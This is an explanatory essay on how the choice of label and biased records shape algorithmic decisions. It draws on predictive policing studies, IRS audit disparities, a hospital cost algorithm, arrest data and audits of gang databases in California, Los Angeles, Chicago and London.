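In their Baltimore simulation, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar and colleagues object that the test that stopped the loop changed the data that went into the model but not the model. To show that PredPol's formula caused the loop, Chapman and colleagues would have had to keep the recording rule and replace the formula.

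### Three algorithms in Baltimore

Under one recording rule, Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol with hot spots policing, the older practice of sending officers wherever crime has recently been dense. They represented hot spots policing with two density maps, each made by placing a smooth bump over every past crime and adding the bumps together. One map used the past month of records, and the other used about a year of records to match what PredPol received.

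The simulation ran for 300 days from 1 January 2019, using the city's own crime data. If k officers were in a neighbourhood, they detected each crime there with probability

1 − 0.5^k

so one officer would detect half the crimes, two would detect 75% and three 87.5%. Every night the detected crimes joined the records that the algorithm used the next day. There were eight settings, which combined 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or aggravated assaults only, and detected crimes alone or with victims' reports added. For the reports, each crime had the same 40% chance of reaching the police, a figure based on national rates. The researchers ran each setting 20 times.

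Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol did best on most measures. It detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest gap between the average police share of Black and white neighbourhoods in five settings, and in six when police numbers were compared with crime. The one-month map, which is closest to ordinary hot spots policing, spread officers least evenly across neighbourhoods in all eight settings.

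PredPol's lead shrank with time, however. On the first day it was the most accurate algorithm in four settings. By the last day the long-history map was the most accurate in six. Inequality also grew in more settings under PredPol than under either map on most measures:

| Settings, out of eight, in which inequality grew | PredPol | One-month map | Long-history map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between individual neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
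| Between Black and white neighbourhoods, police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Between Black and white neighbourhoods, average police share | 4 | 2 | 2 |

A city that ran a short pilot might therefore choose PredPol for its fairness and later find that it had lost that advantage. Semsar and colleagues did not run the simulation long enough to see whether the ranking reverses. Where the racial gap narrowed, patrols had started out favouring neighbourhoods of one race and were shifting towards those of the other, so a longer run might have opened a gap in the opposite direction.

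PredPol moved officers towards Black neighbourhoods when its data included only aggravated assaults. When the data included all crimes, it moved them towards white neighbourhoods in most settings, and most of the places it over-policed were white, including Mount Vernon and Canton. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations.

Together with the results from Bogotá, this counts against the claim that feedback always harms the same groups. A feedback loop amplifies one area's existing lead in recorded crime, and that area can be rich or poor, Black or white. The Oakland result holds for drug records in a city whose police had concentrated drug enforcement in a few neighbourhoods. It is a good reason to expect harm to Black residents from similar records, but weak evidence of what a burglary model will do in another city.

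The Baltimore result has an important weakness of its own, which is that Semsar and colleagues treat the recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened. They call a neighbourhood over-policed if its share of officers exceeds its share of those crimes. Suppose two neighbourhoods have 100 crimes each, but the database holds 60 from the first and 30 from the second. If the second gets 40% of the patrols, it counts as over-policed because it has 33% of the recorded crime, even though it has half of the actual crime. If Baltimore's records overstate crime in Black neighbourhoods, some of the white neighbourhoods that seemed over-policed may have had too few officers. In the simulation, every neighbourhood also had the same reporting rate, which excludes the problem found in Bogotá, and patrols deterred nobody.

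### The Los Angeles trial

Brantingham and colleagues studied real officers, because simulated ones do only what a program tells them. They used a randomised trial that ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 squares, each 500 feet on a side, and were encouraged to patrol them when they had time. Either PredPol's algorithm or a police analyst had chosen the squares. Each day's map was selected at random, and the officers didn't know that there were two kinds.

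The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars. At the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts', but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

To look for racial bias, Brantingham and colleagues compared the Black, Latino and white shares of arrests on days when the algorithm chose the squares and days when analysts did. They found no significant difference across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the chosen squares (p = 0.40). Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's squares as in the analysts', but those squares also had more crime. Arrests per reported crime were similar in two divisions and lower with the algorithm in the third (8.5% against 14.9%).

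Two of the three researchers had co-founded PredPol. The design is still a strong one for the question it addresses, which is whether replacing an analyst with this algorithm changes who gets arrested. It can't detect a bias that affects both kinds of day. Write s for a group's share of offending, b for the amount that existing police practice adds to its share of arrests, and a for anything further that the algorithm adds. Then:

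share on algorithm days − share on analyst days = (s + b + a) − (s + b) = a

The existing bias cancels out, however large it is. If Black residents committed 30% of offences but made up 45% of arrests on both kinds of day, the trial would find no difference, even though there was a 15-point bias on both.

The two arms probably had a lot in common. The same officers patrolled the same divisions, and the algorithm and the analysts could both draw on the department's crime reports. Because the maps alternated at random from day to day, crimes recorded on both kinds of day went into the same history, so any feedback that distorted this history over months would have affected both the algorithm's and the analysts' choices. Semsar and colleagues also point out that the trial did not examine how police concentrate after long use of the algorithm.

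With victim-reported property crime as the target, the trial found no detectable change in the racial mix of arrests when the algorithm took over from the analysts. A non-significant difference doesn't prove that a is exactly zero. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not show whether the arrests themselves were biased. They also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest, and they warn that the result might not hold for a system built on arrests or discretionary offences.

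### Comparing patrolled and unpatrolled squares

A city deciding whether to send these patrols at all needs to compare places with and without them. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, did this in a large US jurisdiction that used PredPol. On 20 November 2019, the police added home and commercial burglaries to the crimes that the software predicted, and officers began to receive a new set of squares. The software kept calculating the old set in the background. Jabri could therefore compare squares that officers were told to patrol with squares of similar predicted risk that the software never showed them, after adjusting for each square's past crime and for overlap between the two sets.

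Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 squares per shift, from an average of 9.3, with no sign that it had moved to the surrounding squares. Calls about gunshots rose by about 0.5 per 1,000. There was weaker evidence of a rise in traffic incidents, which officers tend to discover themselves.

These results suggest that patrols can both raise and lower later risk scores within one system. PredPol's records included gunshot calls, so patrols that prompt more of these calls would raise a square's future score. But the same patrols prevented thefts and assaults, which would lower the score by more. Jabri notes that the direction of the feedback depends on which crimes go into the prediction. A police force that predicted traffic offences would have more reason to worry about runaway feedback than one that predicted burglary.

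Other field evidence suggests that patrols need not produce many arrests. Akpinar and colleagues describe a randomised trial in Pittsburgh in which officers made 4 arrests in 20,000 patrols of predicted hot spots. Serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that crime fell. In 11 jurisdictions that supplied arrest records, The Markup found the same arrest rate in predicted areas whether or not PredPol had made a prediction for that period. This result is hard to reconcile with a fast feedback loop driven by arrests, though it could also mean that officers often ignored the predictions.

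Jabri found racial differences in arrests. When officers received a square to patrol, arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell but arrests of Black people did not. The disparity was clearest when the analysis included the surrounding squares (p = 0.019). Traffic arrests in the patrolled squares also disproportionately affected Black people.

The Los Angeles trial could have missed this pattern, because officers there were patrolling chosen squares on both kinds of day. If patrols in high-crime places lead to unequal arrests no matter who picks the places, researchers can detect this only by comparing patrolled squares with unpatrolled ones. Jabri's evidence is also limited, because the jurisdiction did not track where officers went and we can't tell from arrests who offended. Fewer arrests of white people might mean that officers treated them more leniently, or that the patrols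 deterred more white offenders.

### Chicago's predictions about people

Chicago's police applied prediction to individuals. Lum and Isaac describe how a police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man, in late 2013 to warn him not to commit any more crimes. McDaniel had no violent criminal record and no recent contact with the police. He was one of about 400 people on the department's "heat list", also called the Strategic Subject List, which used arrest data and location to forecast who might become involved in violence.

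Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated the list in 2016. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) cites their evaluation and the Shreveport trial as finding no evidence that such tools prevent crime.

Such a list is also hard to validate with later arrests. If detectives check the list first after a shooting, the people on it will be arrested more often than equally violent people who are not, and the list will look more accurate than it is. Later gunshot injuries are a better outcome to test, since a victim usually needs a hospital whether or not the police had been watching him.

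Rotaru and colleagues (2022) built an accurate predictor of crime in Chicago and used it to look for bias in enforcement. A model that captures the normal pattern of crime and arrests might reveal where the police respond differently, but its accuracy is not enough to establish bias. Suppose such a model shows that arrests rise less after an increase in crime in poor neighbourhoods than in rich ones. The police may be neglecting poor neighbourhoods, or witnesses there may be less willing to talk, or the additional crimes may be harder to solve. As with the searches of drivers, we could not tell from the records alone which explanation is right.

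## Studies that compare the record with an independent measure

Researchers can measure target error directly when an institution also has an outcome measure that doesn't depend on whom it suspected. Such measures are rare in policing, but tax agencies and hospitals have them.

### Tax audits chosen by suspicion and at random

Most audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) happen because something about a tax return looks wrong. The IRS also audits roughly 14,000 people a year at random to estimate how much tax the public fails to report. Examiners go through these returns almost line by line. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses both kinds of audit. Its data include about 148 million returns for the 2014 tax year, 780,000 ordinary audits of those returns, and nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014.

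The ordinary audits reveal errors only among people the IRS chose to check, and their results can be wrong. If someone doesn't answer an audit letter, the IRS generally disallows the credit or deduction in question, and Black taxpayers are less likely to answer. A model trained on these results could learn to treat an unanswered letter as a false claim. The random audits give a better estimate of how common each kind of error is among all taxpayers.

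The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood. Suppose that 12% of taxpayers are Black, and that one taxpayer's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, their surname twice as common, and an address in their neighbourhood four times as common. The odds that this taxpayer is Black rise from 12:88 to 288:88 (12 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 288), a probability of 77%. This calculation assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably not quite true.

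The researchers then turned these probabilities into audit rates in two ways. Write b for the probability that a taxpayer is Black, and Y for the audit (1 if there was one, 0 if not). One estimate divides each taxpayer between the groups in proportion to b:

audit rate for Black taxpayers = Σ bY / Σ b

If the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same b, this estimate understates the gap, because it counts some of those extra audits toward the other group. The other estimate fits a straight line to the audit rate as b goes from 0 to 1 and uses the slope as the gap. It overstates the gap if audits rise with b even among people of the same race, which could happen if people with distinctively Black names tend to have lower incomes. Elzayn and colleagues matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. Both conditions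 held in the matched data, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

On the lower estimate, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of everyone else, a ratio of 2.9. On the higher estimate, the ratio was 4.7. The researchers found similar gaps in four other tax years between 2010 and 2018.

Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers that is larger for those with children. Black taxpayers claim it more often than others, and the IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as non-claimants, a policy that goes back to a 1997 deal in Washington that preserved the credit's funding in exchange for tougher enforcement. But the higher claim rate accounted for only about a fifth of the gap. At least 70% came from unequal audit rates among claimants, though other reasonable ways of dividing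 up the gap put that share between 32% and 83%. On the lower estimate, the audit rate was 3.00% for Black claimants and 1.04% for other claimants.

Automated programs that did not use race chose most of these audits, so officials' prejudice against individual taxpayers is unlikely to have caused the gap. Differences in how much tax people failed to report don't explain it either. The researchers grouped claimants by that amount and found that the IRS had audited Black claimants at a higher rate in every group.

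### What the IRS chose to look for

Much of the gap came from the choice of objective. The main program for auditing EITC claimants looks for people who claimed too much in refundable credits, which the government pays even to someone who owes no tax. It gives much less weight to unreported income.

To test the effect of this choice, Elzayn and colleagues treated the claimants in the random audits as a population whose true errors were known. They simulated selecting 1.45% of them, the real audit rate, with the objective of finding either overclaimed credits or all unreported tax. For each objective, they used a realistic model, which predicted errors from information available before an audit, and a perfect model, which ranked people by what the audit had found.

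| Objective | Model | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average unreported tax per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed credits | Realistic | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Overclaimed credits | Perfect | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| All unreported tax | Realistic | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| All unreported tax | Perfect | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

Greater accuracy narrowed the gap under both objectives, but only a change of objective reversed it. Perfecting the credit model reduced the gap by 0.67 percentage points, from 1.75 to 1.08. Switching the realistic model to the broader objective moved the gap by 3.01 points, from 1.75 in one direction to 1.26 in the other. That model also found slightly more unreported tax per audit than a perfect search for overclaimed credits.

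Two invented taxpayers show why the objective matters. A woman claims the credit for a nephew who lived with her for five months, although the rules require more than half the year. A self-employed roofer reports $18,000 of income and hides another $90,000, which makes him look poor enough to qualify. Auditing the roofer would bring in far more money, but most of it would be tax on his hidden income. A program that counts only overclaimed credits could rank the woman above him.

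The random audits found a wrongly claimed dependant on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of non-Black claimants' returns. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that a lower marriage rate among Black Americans partly explains the difference, because the rules can prevent someone from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help to support the child. About 0.21% of non-Black claimants were in the top 1% of people who underreported business income, ranked by amount, compared with 0.05% of Black claimants.

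Capability error probably also widened the gap, since the realistic credit model produced a larger gap than the perfect one. One possible reason is that the IRS uses birth records to check who can claim a child, and the father's details are missing from those records more often for children on Black taxpayers' returns.

The credit objective is a target error if the IRS wants to find unpaid tax, because overclaimed credits are a poor target for that purpose. If the IRS mainly wants to stop improper credit payments, the target is right, and critics should object to that aim instead. Elzayn and colleagues point out that Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize overclaimed credits over other errors.

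The broader objective would cost more to pursue. An audit costs about $370 if the claimant has substantial business income and $23 if not, and the share of audits involving such income would rise from 3% to 93%. The average audit would therefore cost about $310 more and find about $4,200 more in unreported tax, though the IRS would not collect all of that. With the same staff, the IRS would have to audit fewer claimants. In 2023 it announced a plan to study whether it could do more business-income audits by mail. Doing more by mail could make the broader objective cheaper, but it would not change the criteria the program uses to select returns.

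The IRS keeps the details of its selection models confidential, so Elzayn and colleagues built their own from largely the same information. Their realistic credit model produced a gap of 1.75 points, close to the 1.96 points in the actual audits, which is good evidence that it resembles the real system. The simulations don't account for whether audits deter other people from cheating. Random audits can also miss hidden income, although this seems to happen mostly among the very rich, who rarely claim the EITC.

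### Health costs and illness

Hospitals record illness as well as spending, so researchers could make a similar comparison for the health-care algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) covers 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital used the algorithm's scores to choose patients for a programme that offered dedicated nurses and extra appointments. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

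At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Yet among patients with the top 5% of scores, average costs in the following year were similar, at $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues note that people may still get less care because of poor transport, jobs that are hard to leave, mistrust of doctors or discrimination.

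A count of chronic conditions is also a record, because it includes only diagnosed conditions. If Black patients' illnesses go undiagnosed more often, the true gap in health is larger than the count shows. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also looked at blood tests and blood pressure readings. At the same score, Black patients had worse results for diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia.

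To estimate how this affected selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital could not expect a better model to match this result, because the simulation used illnesses that no model could have predicted perfectly.

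In a second experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, on the same two-thirds of the data and without race, and tested them on the remaining third. One model predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group chosen by the total-cost model and 26.7% of the group chosen by the chronic-conditions model.

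The chronic-conditions model was worse at identifying high-cost patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model. A hospital that judged the models only by how well they predicted spending would therefore choose the total-cost model, which selected fewer Black patients.

Doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of the bias, much less than a prediction of illness would have. Of the patients actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random from those with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had enrolled those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level.

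According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted costs with predicted health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* puts the reduction at 84%.

### Arrests compared with reported violence

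For crime, the nearest equivalent is to compare arrests with all incidents police know about, including those that led to no arrest. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) did this for violent crime. Many evaluators of risk tools prefer arrests for violence as a label because they think police have less discretion over violent crimes than over drug offences.

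The data cover about 3.5 million incidents in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, and the police had recorded the race of each as Black or white.

| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested | Average gap within states (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% | 11 |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% | 6 |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% | 6 |
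| Murder | 73% | 67% | 2 |
| Rape | 27% | 25% | 2 |

For robbery and assault, police were more likely to arrest white offenders than Black offenders, so among these incidents arrests understate offending by Black people relative to white people. Critics of arrest data usually expect the opposite. The gaps for murder and rape were small.

Geography explains much of this pattern. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis and 54% of those in the Nashville area. In each place, they arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and 5% of those with a white offender, so across the state Black offenders were much less likely to be arrested.

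Fogliato and colleagues suggest two reasons why arrest rates are lower where more offenders are Black. Police may put less effort into solving crimes against Black victims, who are the victims in most violent crimes by Black offenders. Residents who distrust the police may also be less willing to help them. The data cannot separate these explanations, and differences in recording practices may also contribute. If police neglect is the cause, the lower arrest rate for Black offenders also reflects a failure to protect Black victims.

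The researchers tried to isolate the role of race by adjusting for the circumstances of each crime, such as whether the offender had a gun or knew the victim. The remaining association between the offender's race and arrest was mostly small, and its direction changed with the set of crimes they examined. For example, white offenders were generally more likely than Black offenders to be arrested when the victim was white, but this difference was smaller or reversed when the victim was Black. Fogliato and colleagues also cite a study by Lantz and Wenger, which found that when Black and white people offended together, the Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested. A developer therefore can't correct arrest data by multiplying each group's figures by a single number.

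For a risk tool, differences in arrest rates between places and offences may matter as much as differences between races. Suppose a man in Memphis and a man in Nashville each commit one simple assault after release. At the average arrest rates, the man in Nashville is about twice as likely to be arrested, so a tool trained on arrests would tend to rate people like him as more dangerous. It would also tend to underrate the risk from people who commit rape, because few of those crimes end in arrest.

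Police-recorded incidents are a much weaker comparison than random tax audits because they exclude the many violent crimes that nobody reports. Some agencies may also leave out incidents that led to no arrest, and the database omits cases that police dismissed as unfounded. The study measures only what happened after the police recorded a crime.

The analysis also required the offender's race, so it excluded crimes in which nobody could describe the offender. When Fogliato and colleagues included all recorded incidents in the same states, the arrest rate was 58% for murder and 24% for robbery. The database usually classifies Hispanic people as white and counts a wrongful arrest as a solved crime.

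### Plentiful labels and meaningful labels

Developers of risk tools could still prefer arrests for violence to arrests for any offence, since violence is usually what courts want to prevent. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* gives the example of a defendant who is unlikely to hurt anyone but very likely to be arrested for possessing drugs. A model trained on arrests for any offence would rate him high-risk. Drug arrests can also be heavily racially biased. According to figures the paper cites, Black people make up 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users.

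Violent arrests are rarer than arrests overall, which makes their rate harder to estimate. Suppose that 30% of released defendants are later arrested for something and 3% for violence. In a sample of 1,000 people, the typical sampling error is about 5% of the estimated rate for any arrest and 18% of the estimated rate for violent arrest. A developer would need about 14 times as many people to estimate the violent rate with the same relative precision.

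*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* also challenges the idea that fairer predictions make the public less safe. In one experiment, a model trained on COMPAS data had to classify Black people and others as low-risk at nearly the same rate. Its accuracy at predicting the label it was trained on fell by about 31% for Black people and 5% for everyone else. The paper argues that this may not be a real loss, because a model can get worse at predicting a biased label while getting better at predicting actual offending.

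That is possible, but the paper had no measure of offending to test it against. The argument is most convincing for labels that include many drug arrests. For robbery and assault, the figures from Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the bias in arrests can be in the opposite direction, so forcing equal rates could make predictions of violence less accurate.

### Changing the label and nothing else

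The tax and health-care experiments provide strong evidence about cause because they changed the label but kept the people, the available information and the training method the same. Any difference in whom the models selected must therefore come from the label, apart from chance variation. An outside comparison of two commercial systems could not show that the label caused a difference, because the systems would probably also differ in their data and design.

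The experiments also show that a disparity can be avoidable even when the available information stays the same. The health-care models all used the same insurance claims, but the Black share of the highest-risk group nearly doubled when the label changed. This is evidence against blaming the original disparity on the patients' data.

Swapping labels does not show which one is better without an independent measure of the intended outcome. The health care programme was meant to help patients with complex needs, and the blood tests supported the view that the chronic-conditions label was closer to those needs. Equal selection rates would not have been enough to show this. In the tax simulations, the realistic model targeting all unreported tax selected other claimants for audit nearly four times as often as Black claimants. The case for that objective depends on how much unpaid tax it finds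 and on whether finding unpaid tax is the right goal for the IRS.

A court could run the same kind of experiment by training one model on arrests for any offence and another on arrests for violence. If the two models rated different people as high-risk, the court would learn that its choice of label mattered, but not which model was closer to the truth.

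## Audits of police databases and gang lists

Police forces rarely have an independent measure of crime to compare with their records, but an auditor can still check the records against the rules and files behind them. She first finds out who may add an entry, what evidence they need, who reviews entries and when entries are removed. Then she samples entries and checks the file behind each one for the evidence the rules require.

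Checking entries against their supporting files tests the target itself, before anyone builds a model on it. The check does not settle whether each person belongs on the list, because a correct entry may have an empty file and an officer's false report may support a wrong one. A sample of listed people also does not reveal who is missing from the list.

### California's gang database

Police agencies across California share CalGang, a database of suspected gang members. In November 2015 it held more than 150,000 people, about 65% of them Hispanic and 21% Black. Under the rules described in the California State Auditor's *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016), an agency could add anyone who met two of ten criteria, such as having a gang tattoo, wearing gang clothing or associating with known gang members. An admission of membership in a jail housing interview was enough by itself,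 and no conviction was needed in either case. The software was supposed to delete a person's record after five years unless an agency entered a new criterion, which restarted the five-year period.

Each CalGang entry refers to a document held elsewhere, such as an arrest report or an officer's field notes, so auditors can check it. The State Auditor selected 25 people's entries from each of four agencies and looked for the supporting documents. It also ran electronic tests on the whole database.

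| What the auditor checked | Number | Problems found |
|---|---|---|
| People listed | 100 | 13 lacked adequate support |
| Criteria entered for those people | 563 | 131 lacked adequate support (23%) |
| Groups listed as gangs | 9 | 8 had no documented proof from the time of entry |
| Entries for under-18s, which require notice to the family | 129 | Over 70% lacked proper notice |
| All records | Over 150,000 | 42 people were under one year old on entry, and 628 had deletion dates beyond the five-year limit |

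The database recorded 28 of the 42 people listed as babies as having admitted to being gang members. Their dates of birth were probably mistyped, but a single careful review would have caught the errors. Another person's record had a criterion dated 9992, which scheduled the record for deletion in 9997.

The unsupported criteria are more serious. Of 70 entries for an arrest "consistent with usual gang activity", 29 lacked support, and in nine of those the auditor could find no arrest. Sonoma County listed one man partly because he had supposedly admitted membership in a jail interview. The interview record showed that he had denied being a current member and had asked not to be housed with the gang. The only criterion with any support was that an officer had seen him in the garage of a house that a known gang member had left.

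Some officials defended their entries with circular arguments. When the auditor asked who the "reliable informant" was for one Los Angeles entry, an official replied that it was the officer who had made the decision. Sonoma's administrator justified counting a man's arrest for illegal ammunition as evidence of gang membership by saying that "possession of ammunition by a gang member is a gang crime".

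The auditor took the same number of people from large and small agencies, so the figure of 13 in 100 is not an estimate for the whole state. Results ranged from 1 of 25 in Santa Clara to 7 of 25 in Sonoma. Even if Sonoma's 25 were a random sample, the true rate there could plausibly lie between 12% and 49%. A random sample of 400 would estimate a rate of 13% to within about three percentage points.

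The auditor was also lenient, rejecting a tattoo or style of dress as evidence only when the file contained no officer's note that it was gang-related. A stricter test would probably have found more errors. But missing paperwork doesn't prove that an entry is false. The eight groups without proof did meet the definition of a gang when the auditor followed up.

Police agencies supervised the database themselves. Together they checked about 330 records a year, and each regional administrator audited his own region. In Sonoma, the sergeant who did the audits also entered about 95% of his agency's records.

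The auditor found at least four appeal cases that cited CalGang to support expert opinions on gang membership, and three agencies admitted using it to screen people for jobs or military service. These uses conflict with what officials told the auditor, which was that a listing has little effect on anyone because CalGang only points to other documents. Three of the four agencies accepted the audit's recommendations, but Sonoma disputed the findings and the standards behind them.

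### Chronic offenders in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles police went a step further and turned their records into a score. Operation LASER, which began in one part of the city in 2011, aimed to reduce gun violence by concentrating on certain places and people. For the people, analysts in each police area added up points:

- five for gang membership
- five for being on parole or probation
- five for any earlier arrest with a handgun
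- five for any violent crime on the person's record
- one for each "quality police contact" in the past two years.

From 2017, people received five points for each violent-crime arrest and each gun incident in the past two years. The 12 people with the highest totals in an area became its "chronic offenders".

Several of these rules could produce target errors. The programme's documents did not explain how to decide who was a gang member. They also said officers could stop and interview listed people. If the resulting card mentioned a gun incident, it could count as another quality contact, so being on the list could help keep someone there. Because every area had to find 12 people, someone in a quiet area could make the list with a total that would have been too low in a violent one.

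The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) found that many police areas did not follow the rules. Of 637 people in the database, 112 had no points, apparently because officers had suggested their names. Of the eight areas inspectors visited, five accepted informal suggestions, two ignored the points, and three listed people arrested only for property crimes.

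Of the 255 people with detailed scores, 44% had at most one arrest for violent crime, and about half had no arrest involving a gun. The inspectors calculated the number of arrests by dividing the points by five, but the original rule gave a person five points whether they had one violent crime or six. Any scores left over from before 2017 would therefore understate people's records of violence, and the newer scores covered only two years.

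The inspectors also examined 101 active cases in detail. They found people who were already in custody, people with only non-violent arrests, and totals that were too high or too low. They had picked the highest and lowest scorers in each area, so the sample shows what kinds of error occurred but not how often.

They checked for racial bias by comparing the active list with arrests for serious violent crime. Black people made up 31% of the list and 34% of the arrests, while Hispanic people made up 53% of the list and 49% of the arrests. The list therefore seems to have added little racial imbalance beyond that in the arrests. Like the Los Angeles trial of PredPol's maps, this comparison cannot detect a bias that both sides share.

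The police suspended the programme in August 2018. Police Magazine (2019) reported the following April that the police chief planned to scrap it.

### Chicago's scattered records and London's matrix

An auditor can't draw a proper sample if nobody knows where all the entries are. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Review of Chicago Police Department's "Gang Database"* (2019) found that the city's "gang database" was a collection of separate databases, forms and mapping tools. The Chicago Reporter's *Watchdog* puts the number of names at 134,000 and notes that even police officials were unsure where all the gang data was.

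The 2019 review counted at least 18 forms and systems that held gang data, according to the inspector general's later *Follow-Up Inquiry on CPD's Gang Database*. The police had no procedure for telling people about a gang designation, hearing their appeals, correcting mistakes or regularly removing old entries. A wrong entry could therefore stay indefinitely without the listed person knowing.

London's Metropolitan Police set up its Gangs Matrix after the 2011 riots. Each of the 32 boroughs kept its own version, which scored people on their risk of gang violence. Amnesty International UK's *Gangs Matrix* reports that the database listed 3,806 people in October 2017, 78% of them Black.

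In November 2018 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, issued an enforcement notice ordering changes to the Metropolitan Police's gangs matrix. The notice was a legal finding, not a statistical audit, so it gives no error rate, but the ICO did identify a practice that would produce systematic errors. According to passages quoted in SCL's *Met Police's use of gang member intelligence gathering database breaches DPA 1998* (2018), some officers presumed that anyone who had been a victim of more than one gang-related crime had gang links. The matrix's guidance also counted being a victim as part of a person's crime history for scoring, so a boy whom gang members had stabbed twice could move up the list because of the attacks.

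The notice also found that the police had set no time limit for keeping entries. Some boroughs removed people from the matrix but then added them to informal lists of "gang associates". The police shared the full matrix with public and private bodies, whose staff could not tell when someone was listed mainly as a victim.

The police removed 374 people from the matrix after the notice, according to BBC News' *Met Police remove 374 names from gangs matrix*. The Mayor of London's *Mayor's intervention results in overhaul of Met's Gangs Matrix* (2020) says that nearly 490 people were removed over a year and that there was little or no evidence linking them to gangs. The ICO then accepted that the police had met the notice's terms, as Local Government Lawyer's *ICO says Metropolitan Police have complied with Gangs Matrix enforcement notice* reports.

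Even after the police complied, the remaining names were not necessarily sound. In 2022, shortly before a court case brought by the human rights group Liberty, the police removed more than 1,100 people, nearly two thirds of those listed (Computer Weekly, *Met police removes nearly two thirds of people from Gangs Matrix*). Some of those removals may have been precautions rather than admissions of error, but the police evidently did not think most of the list was worth defending. According to Liberty's *Harms of Gangs Matrix set to be repeated, groups warn* (2024), the police conceded that the matrix was unlawful.

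The Metropolitan Police stopped using the Gangs Violence Matrix on 13 February 2024 and planned to destroy its data a year later. Its replacement, the Violence Harm Assessment, scores people by their offences and lists them for a limited time. Ffrench and Whitfield report that 67% of the people listed are Black and call the assessment discriminatory. That percentage alone cannot show how much of the racial disparity comes from differences in violence and how much from differences in police recording.

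### Do bad records reach working systems?

An error in a database harms more people if software learns from it. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) investigated whether predictive policing software in the US had learned from "dirty data", their term for records shaped by corrupt, biased or unlawful policing, including planted evidence and manipulated statistics. They looked for places where police had developed or used such software during a period for which official investigations or court-monitored agreements documented these practices.

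They identified 13 jurisdictions. In nine, records from the period of misconduct were available to train or inform the software, and in the other four the evidence was unclear. Because they chose places where the misconduct and the software overlapped, the nine cases can't show how common the problem is nationally. Finding that records were available is also weaker than finding that they were used, and the three detailed cases differ on whether they were.

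The evidence is strongest for Chicago. The city's "heat list" of individuals used arrests for drugs, weapons and violence. The mayor's office said the list no longer used gang affiliation, but the police confirmed it did. Federal investigators who reviewed police records from 2011 to 2016 found a pattern of unconstitutional force. Arrests by a police department with documented misconduct therefore entered a working system. Richardson and colleagues do not establish how many of those arrests were unlawful or how much they changed anyone's score. Someone with access to the system could measure the effect on scores by removing the suspect arrests and recalculating.

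False records in Chicago could also pass an audit. The federal investigators had video that contradicted officers' reports, and some of those reports had led to false arrests and convictions. An auditor who compared such an arrest with the officer's report would have found the arrest fully supported.

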